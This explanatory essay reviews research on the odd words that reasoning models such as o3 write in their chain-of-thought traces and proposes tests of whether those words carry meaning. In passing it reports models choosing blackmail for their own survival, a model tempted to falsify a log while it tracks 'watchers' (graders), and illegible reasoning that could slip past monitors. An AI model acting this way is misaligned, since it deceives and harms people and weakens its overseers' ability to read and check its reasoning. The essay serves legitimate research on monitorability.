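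Biddulph concludes that the model could mostly do without its trace, and he attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format. The scores are less impressive after allowing for guessing. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing with one prompt and a little over 60% with the other. It may have lost the rest because the format confused it, as he believes, or because it still partly relied on the trace.

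Other versions of the experiment show how rewarding correct answers can reinforce irrelevant text. When the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, mentioning income tended to lead the model to the right decision. When the rule was to approve those with a negative net income, mentioning income usually led to the wrong decision, because the model would recommend the richer applicants. It did better when it ignored income or focused on an applicant's irrelevant master's degree. Arditi and colleagues found that training tended to increase mentions of a fact initially associated with correct answers and reduce mentions of one associated with wrong answers. Biddulph therefore advises readers to ask why traces like the one they are reading were associated with high reward during training, instead of assuming that every part of a trace helps.

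A commenter doubted that useless text would survive if the developer penalised length. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably remove it, but feared that it would also encourage the model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens. Under GRPO, useless words should last longest on problems that the model often gets wrong, because the method divides score differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the penalty is 0.001 points per token, and eight attempts are all correct and equally long except for ten useless tokens in one, that attempt scores only 0.01 less than the others. But the standard deviation is also small, so the attempt's credit is −2.65. When only two of the eight are correct, the standard deviation is much larger, and the same ten tokens change an attempt's credit by about 0.02. Real attempts also differ in length by hundreds of tokens for other reasons,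 which would hide most of the effect.

Biddulph acknowledges that his account fits one OpenAI model badly. The model had dropped words such as "the" and "is", which suggests that training favored using fewer tokens, yet it still wrote long passages that seemed useless. He suggests that very long attempts sometimes ran out of space or time and received no reward. The model could have learned from this to leave out small words without learning to leave out useless lines of reasoning.

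His account is better at explaining why useless text stays in a trace than why that text is odd. The loan traces were in ordinary English. If "vantage" is vestigial, something must first have made the model write it.

Jozdien uses "vestigial" in a slightly different sense. He suggests that odd tokens contain no reasoning themselves but trigger the computation in which useful reasoning happens. Biddulph objected that "vestigial" means useless, and said that removing the tokens could hurt a model simply because it had adapted to them. He proposed fine-tuning a model on its own traces with the illegible parts deleted or replaced by dots. If those parts conveyed nothing, the model should learn to do about as well without them.

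### Filler that clears the context

A model's next words depend strongly on the text just before them. After pages of failed attempts at a problem, that text makes similar attempts more likely, and the model has no simple way to ignore it. A hundred tokens of nonsense would separate the failed attempts from whatever comes next. If the model then tries a new approach and succeeds, training reinforces the nonsense along with the approach.

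1a3orn illustrates this with a trace in which o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then considers what it has to answer. He says long, cluttered contexts are known to make models perform worse, so a model could benefit from a break in one without being tired. This is his reply to an objection he expects from readers, that he is treating a model too much like a tired person.

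Transformers can still use text from thousands of tokens earlier, so the filler would weaken the old approach's influence without removing it. We also need to know what the model would have done without the filler. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to decipher its own odd words, it broke out of a loop and tried a new method, but it had already tried several methods before the loop began.

The explanation makes two predictions of its own. Odd words should come in long bursts, and they should be rarer in models that can use tools, because a tool's output also breaks up the text. Neither prediction fits the evidence well. The long repetitions in o3 seem to come mostly from safety training, not from the stage that rewarded only results, and Meta saw gibberish increase especially in programming tasks that involved tools.

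Another commenter suggests that certain words might put a model into a useful frame of mind, and reports chanting "math math math" before thinking about mathematics. The choice of word would then matter, but if the purpose were only to clear the context, almost any filler should work, including the rows of dots in METR's published excerpts from GPT-5. A commenter who looked at those rows found that nearly all of them had exactly 16 dots, so their length is unlikely to carry a message.

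### Natural drift and conflicting habits

Supporters of natural drift think a model's wording changes during training because the reward doesn't determine it, each update changes it a little, and nothing keeps it close to English. The language of people isolated on an island for centuries would change in a similar way, without necessarily becoming better suited to the island. If this explanation is right, the new wording would still mean something, but it would be no better than the old.

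Sullivan and Koller agree about the freedom but don't think it causes drift by itself. They cite the RL's Razor hypothesis, which holds that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the starting model, so they expect drift mainly on tasks that are new to the model.

1a3orn doubts that drift is the whole explanation, because penalizing strange language should then not hurt performance, and DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly reduced it. That small drop may have other causes. A commenter pointed out that many developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting version, which should limit drift. The commenter added that such a penalty can also create oddities. A program trained to land a simulated spacecraft kept firing its rockets at random after landing because its starting version had fired at random.

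Conflicting habits could produce a different sort of oddity. A model may learn one way of working for chemistry and another for programming, and write nonsense when a question triggers both. Distracted people similarly mix up two sensible routines when they put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

On this account, odd words should appear mainly on unusual questions, such as those that combine two distant subjects. They shouldn't increase greatly over training, since the model can learn to resolve the conflict with practice. But words such as "scoreboard" did increase greatly across OpenAI's checkpoints. Conflicts might still explain an occasional garbled sentence, and 1a3orn doesn't claim that they explain more.

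### Imitation of hurried notes

Before reinforcement learning, a model is trained on a lot of rough human writing, including notes people make while solving problems. Those notes drop verbs, shorten names and contain typing errors. If this style is associated with solving problems, reinforcement learning should make the model use it more, and the model will seem to have invented a shorthand that it learned from human writing.

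Imitation is a good explanation of clipped grammar, and it accounts for "Dg" and the Chinese typing error in DeepSeek V3.2's traces. It is a poor explanation of the words o3 overuses, as in "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", because people don't take notes like that. 1a3orn accepts that OpenAI's early reasoning models show a different kind of strangeness.

### What the explanations predict

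One of the predictions concerns the frequencies of words. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare, in a pattern known as Zipf's law. If we rank the words from most to least common, the word at rank $r$ has a frequency of roughly

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+b)^a}$$

where $C$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that we fit to the text. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the second word is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. 1a3orn expects the words of a working language to follow this law, and sees no reason why by-products or filler should.

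The table combines his predictions with others that follow from each explanation's premises.

| Explanation | Fewer tokens per solved problem? | Stable meanings? | Harm from deleting the odd words? | Zipf's law? | Different words in different runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Yes | Yes | A lot | Yes | Possibly |
| By-product | No | No | Little or none | No reason to expect it | Yes, if chance picked the words |
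| Filler that clears the context | Unclear | No | Some | No reason to expect it | Yes, since most fillers would work |
| Natural drift | No | Yes, at any one checkpoint | Yes, unless plain words replace them | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicting habits | No | No | Little or none | No reason to expect it | Unclear |
| Imitation of notes | Not necessarily | Yes, the human ones | Yes, where the notes contain reasoning | Yes | No |

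The best test of the efficient-language explanation is whether the odd words themselves save tokens, because no other explanation requires them to. Shorter traces alone are not enough evidence, since a model can also shorten its traces by checking its work less.

If an odd word has a stable meaning, then language, drift or imitation is a more likely explanation than by-products, filler or conflicts. In OpenAI's findings, the growing use of "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight is hard to explain as a by-product, but the use of "disclaim" and "illusions" in broken stretches of text is not. The two groups of words may therefore have different explanations.

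Deleting the odd words doesn't clearly distinguish the explanations, because four of the six predict at least some harm. Replacing each odd word with a plain equivalent is a better way to tell an efficient language from drift. The model should do as well as before if the words had merely drifted, but should lose some of its advantage if they formed a more efficient language.

Zipf's law is the weakest test. Letters and spaces typed at random also produce word frequencies that roughly follow it, so a good fit wouldn't prove that the odd words form a language. Most of an o3 trace is still English and would follow the law anyway, so an analyst would have to test the odd words alone. There may be too few of them.

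Comparisons between training runs have given mixed results. Sullivan and Koller found signs that separate runs drifted in different directions, as we would expect from chance. But "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared repeatedly in the experiments reported in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. This is unlikely to happen by chance alone, so something in the starting model or the training data probably favoured those words. The researchers suggest checking how likely the starting model was to write them.

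The right explanation may also change during training. 1a3orn describes a word that begins as a by-product, survives because it happens to clear the context, and ends up with a meaning. A commenter on the LessWrong experiments gave a reason to expect the last step, which is that a model that will write a nonsense word anyway does at least as well by sometimes putting the word to use. Researchers could then find the odd words useless in one model, replaceable in a second and necessary in a third, even if the words had started the same way in all three.

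## Do the odd words do any work?

An odd word can have a stable meaning without helping the model reach its answer, and vice versa. Its meaning is stable if the model uses it for the same thing from one trace to the next, so that a reader who learned the meaning could follow later uses. The word helps if the model does worse without it.

| | Helps the model reach its answer | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
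| Stable meaning | "Dg" for "Dog" in DeepSeek V3.2's logic puzzles | Remarks about survival in traces that end in blackmail |
| No stable meaning | Dots between a question and its answer | A long loop of "disclaim" and "illusions", probably |

Later steps of a puzzle refer back to "Dg", so V3.2 would presumably lose track of the dog without it. The remarks about survival come from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone. For each model, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail, then restarted each trace 100 times from every sentence. Statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" are clear, but keeping them out of the trace hardly changed what the models did.

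If "watchers" means the graders, a monitor learns something from the word even if deleting it wouldn't change the answer. Whether the word is useful matters more to someone trying to predict if training will keep favouring it.

Whether odd words are useful also depends on what they are compared with. "Dg" helps compared with having no name for the dog, but not compared with "Dog". In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist wrote that R1's gibberish wasn't helping it. Jozdien objected that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than legible reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed, and explained that he had meant the gibberish didn't help compared with legible text. He suspected that it was also no better than stopping early, but he hadn't tested that.

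### Five tests

Suppose a model that is tempted to falsify a log writes, "The watchers might check the log, so I should record the true value." A researcher who can edit the trace could try five things and see whether the model still records the true value:

- delete "watchers"
- swap it for a synonym, such as "graders"
- swap it for a random word, a different one each time
- rename it consistently, so that every "watchers" in the trace becomes "lanterns"
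- cut the trace just before the word, block the word, and let the model write the rest again many times

The table shows what we would expect to see if the word's meaning matters, if only that exact word works because it triggers some learned behaviour, if any filler would work, or if the word has no effect.

| Test | Meaning matters | Exact word matters | Any filler will do | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
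| Delete | Harm | Harm | Harm | No change |
| Synonym | No change | Harm | No change | No change |
| Random word | Harm | Harm | No change | No change |
| Consistent renaming | Little harm, if the context makes the new name clear | Harm | No change | No change |
| Cut and resample | Harm, unless the model makes the point in other words | Harm | No change, if other words fill the space | No change |

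The most obvious test is to delete the odd word, but this shows only whether the word is useful. Replacing it with a synonym tests whether the model relies on the word's meaning or uses the word itself as a cue. If renaming the word consistently does no harm but swapping it at random does, the word is working like a variable in algebra, where $x$ can be any letter as long as it is the same one throughout.

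Negating the word would be a useful additional test. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a 2026 paper, trained models to associate an artificial token with misbehaviour, then negated the token in the prompt. No model both interpreted the negation correctly and avoided misbehaviour entirely, so the token's presence affected behaviour more than its meaning in context did. The equivalent test for "watchers" would change the sentence to "No watchers will check the log". A model that responds to the meaning should then be more willing to falsify the log.

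*Token level forking paths in reasoning traces* uses resampling to measure how much each token contributes to a correct answer. The author cut a correct trace at one token, let the model finish it about 20 times, counted the correct answers, and then did the same at the next token. A token's contribution is the change in the success rate when it is added to the trace. Nobody has to edit the trace, because chance decides whether the next token is "vantage" or something else, much as patients are randomly assigned in a drug trial.

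Detecting a small effect takes many attempts. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 11 percentage points. A researcher would need about 1,560 attempts with the word and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%.

Testing one use at a time may also reveal little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single token or step is often not enough to produce a measurable effect, so it removes groups of steps instead. A model can also reintroduce an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to intervene before an idea stayed out of a trace. Remarks about survival stayed out after about one to four interventions, while important planning statements were harder to remove and had large effects once they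 were gone. A test of "vantage" therefore has to remove or block every use. One user wanted to try this on o3, but OpenAI's interface didn't seem to allow it for reasoning models.

### When the edit itself does the damage

The main objection to editing is that the model would never have written the edited trace. If it then does worse, the cause could be the unfamiliar text and not the missing word. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activity could tell edited from unedited traces, with up to 99.6% accuracy for paraphrased reasoning. A synonym swap is a small paraphrase, so even this mildest of the five tests may detectably change the model's internal activity, although that change needn't affect the answer.

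*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) deleted tokens from questions one at a time and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100% to roughly zero. These were questions, not reasoning traces, but if deleting an ordinary word like "hard" can have that effect, a large drop after deleting "vantage" wouldn't show that "vantage" has a special role.

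An edit can also understate how much a sentence matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the blackmail rate very little, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. So if deleting a word changes nothing, that is also only weak evidence that the word doesn't matter.

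The natural control is to make the same edits to ordinary words that are about as frequent in the traces and about as predictable where they appear. We should match on frequency in the traces rather than on the web because "vantage" is rare on the web but common in o3's traces. The matched words may well carry content, so it helps to add a second control using words we can do without, like "okay". Here is an invented result for deleting 20 words from each trace.

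| Words deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Odd words, such as "vantage" | 52% |
| Equally rare ordinary words, such as "carbon" | 45% |
| Dispensable words, such as "okay" | 53% |

Deleting the odd words causes a drop from 60% to 52%, but this is weak evidence that they help, because deleting "okay" causes a drop of 7 points. Only 1 of the 8 points seems to come from the odd words themselves, compared with 8 of the 15 points for words like "carbon".

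Researchers with open-weight models can mask tokens, which is gentler than deleting them because it leaves the words in place and only stops later tokens from drawing on them. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B's traces, using random stretches of the same size as a control. The control mattered because deleting the stretches that scored highest on the paper's measure did only 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points more damage than random deletion on two sets of mathematics problems.

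### Cutting out the illegible parts

The closest experiment to a deletion test on strange text is in Jozdien's paper on illegible traces. He had a judge score each trace in chunks of 5,000 characters, cut the trace where the illegibility score passed a threshold, and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell, and chunks of 500 characters gave a similar drop. He concluded that the illegible parts were useful to the models.

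A commenter pointed out that the cut removes everything after the first illegible stretch, including any good reasoning. In the commenter's invented example, a model adds 43, 29, 86 and 12 and writes "marinade" between the steps. If we cut at the first "marinade", the model has only reached 72 and will probably give a wrong total, even though "marinade" contributed nothing. A better test would remove the nonsense words and leave the sums.

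Jozdien replied that even capable models have trouble identifying which words are nonsense. One garbled passage contained the phrase "leading possibly to three product calculation", and the model's answer was three. When he asked a Claude model to explain the passage, it could only report that it was confused. He had also avoided letting models continue reasoning after the cut, because they often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed.

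Like Biddulph, the commenter preferred to fine-tune the model on traces without the illegible content. The commenter was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%, while Jozdien expected a bigger fall for traces as illegible as o3's. Nobody seems to have run the experiment. If the retrained model did well, that would show the words are dispensable. But the original model might still have relied on them, because retraining can teach a new way to solve the same problems.

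Even ordinary English often fails tests like these. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which 30 to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. By contrast, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that 74 to 88% of the steps from OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on a set of medical questions.

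Task difficulty may explain part of the difference. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a trace, cut off the rest and made the model continue, and found that written steps mattered more on tasks that were harder for the model. Odd words should therefore be tested on hard problems. If deleting "vantage" from the reasoning on an easy problem changes nothing, deleting much of the plain English around it might change nothing either.

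A word can also make a model's reasoning worse. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studied single tokens in mathematical reasoning after which a model's chance of success drops sharply, and found that removing the first such token could make a failing trace succeed. An experimenter should therefore check whether deleting odd words raises accuracy.

### Showing o3 its own words

Outsiders don't have access to o3's raw traces, so they have put its odd words into prompts. One LessWrong user asked o3 for a cryptic sudoku and included strings such as "marinade disclaim illusions" in the request. o3 wrote the puzzle without commenting on them. When the user replaced them with other out-of-place words, including "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 remarked on the phrase and called it a stylistic choice. The user tentatively suggested that the odd words are padding that slightly changes the model's internal state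 without meaning anything. Another user reported the same behaviour from GPT-5.

The test is clever, but its result is fragile. Someone else ran the same "glitch" prompt, and o3 mentioned only that it wanted "a more glitchy feel". "Glitch" also suggests a theme for a puzzle, which "disclaim" doesn't. For a fairer comparison, this person tried near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions". o3 mentioned them once, briefly and wrongly, saying the user was "renouncing references". These were a few single attempts, and OpenAI's developer platform showed only summaries of the traces, which could have left out a remark about the odd words. Chatbots also learn to ignore stray text, because people paste it in by accident.

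Nostalgebraist asked o3 to keep thinking about "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" until it understood what the phrase meant. o3 treated it as a puzzle set by somebody else. It counted the letters in each word, converted the counts to letters, and listed synonyms ("soak" for "marinade", "split" for "parted") to see whether their initials spelled anything. Then it suggested that the phrase was nonsense and began repeating the words it was analysing in a loop. It came out of the loop with "(lol)", tried shifting the words' initials along the alphabet, and later fell into several more loops. It never mentioned that it was using the same words it had been asked to explain.

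Schoen was surprised by how unfamiliar the words seemed to o3, but he saw no reason to infer from this whether the model can use them in its own reasoning. A model may handle a word differently in the prompt than in its reasoning trace. Nostalgebraist replied that in his experiment the analysis and the loops appeared side by side in the same trace, but he said he was not all that convinced by his own evidence.

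An experiment with a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, is relevant to Schoen's reply. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained it so that using the word to ask for a kind of answer produced a single sentence. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, it gave some odd but potentially reasonable ones, including "absence" and "no". A model can therefore sometimes say something sensible about a word whose meaning comes only from training, which makes o3's failure more significant. But Gemma was both trained and tested with its word in prompts, whereas o3 learned to write "vantage" in its traces.

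The string was also a poor test of meaning. English speakers use "the" correctly but would struggle to define it, and few could interpret eight jumbled English words. A fairer test would give o3 real sentences from its traces and have it choose between two possible meanings of the odd word, with equally rare ordinary words as a control.

### Dots that help

Some meaningless text does help models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that when several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, answer without written reasoning, they get more questions right if meaningless filler follows the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

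Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in two open-weight models, whose internal activity they could examine. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a remembered fact | 54% → 72% | Not given |
| Add two remembered facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name the model must work out | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
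| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The dots mean nothing to a reader, but the models calculate while processing them. When DeepSeek had to add two atomic numbers, the researchers could find the first number in its internal activity at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. They then copied the stored activity at the dots between problems that differed in one fact. With 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both problems, so copying only the text would have changed nothing.

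Filler doesn't always help. *Think Fast* (2026) gave leading models sequences of 10 to 1,000 numbers as filler and found practically no effect across its benchmarks, although repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Opus models. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a clear intermediate result, such as an atomic number, and filler may help most on tasks like these.

The choice of filler also matters. Scrambled numbers and letters helped DeepSeek less than orderly ones. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most kinds of filler made one model much worse at multiplication. When at least a quarter of the filler was animal names, the model stopped giving short answers and wrote until the server timed out. The random-word test could therefore mislead, because "lanterns" could hurt performance by disrupting the format of a trace even if the word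 it replaced meant nothing.

Training can also make text useful when its content is irrelevant. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models on corrupted traces unrelated to the problems they accompanied. These models did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar problems. "Vantage" could therefore help o3 without meaning anything, but the filler results come from models that couldn't reason in words, whereas o3 already has thousands of tokens of written reasoning in which to calculate.

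### Long loops and single uses

People who disagree about almost everything else in o3's traces agree that the long loops are probably useless. Schoen thinks that repeated identical sequences almost certainly do nothing useful, but that some uses of the odd words certainly do. Nostalgebraist also thinks that the loops don't help enough to justify their length, and says in *The unintelligibility is ours* that he and Schoen agree on this. 1a3orn calls the repetition a weakness or the result of bugs.

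Their argument that the loops are useless rests mostly on how wasteful the loops look. In nostalgebraist's experiment, a single loop ran to almost 200 words and said nothing new. But filler dots look just as wasteful, and they can double a model's score. Still, the gains from filler level off and then shrink when the filler gets very long, and Brauer and colleagues found that the activity at the dots looked more like one ordinary step of calculation spread over many positions than like step-by-step reasoning. A loop late in a long trace probably adds little. The method Brauer and colleagues used could settle the question for a model whose weights are available. Researchers would copy the stored activity at a loop from one problem into another and check whether the answer changes.

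The evidence that individual uses do some work is better, but most of it concerns what the words mean. Besides "watchers", o3 wrote "This overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions", where "overshadows" clearly means "overrides". Some words, such as "marinade", look less like vocabulary. In one set of published traces, 100 of its 114 uses were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". The user who had proposed the padding explanation took this as evidence against it, because padding doesn't need a fixed order. But a stock phrase could as easily be a habit as a message.

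Schoen thinks that deleting "Myself" or "Redwood" where o3 uses them would obviously be a bad idea. Nostalgebraist agrees that removing the odd words would probably harm the model, but he thinks o3 has merely settled into a way of working that includes them. Both views are guesses, because no published experiment appears to have deleted or replaced the odd words in o3's traces, or examined the model's internal activity where they occur.

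OpenAI could do both, and has already altered o3's internal activity for another purpose, pushing it towards or away from a direction meant to separate evaluation from real use. This had mixed effects on the model's behaviour. Outsiders can't use gpt-oss-120b as a substitute, because Schoen's team didn't see the odd vocabulary in it. The best alternative may be the small models that picked up "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" at high temperature. They are small enough to run thousands of times, and researchers could repeat every test on checkpoints from before and after the words appeared.
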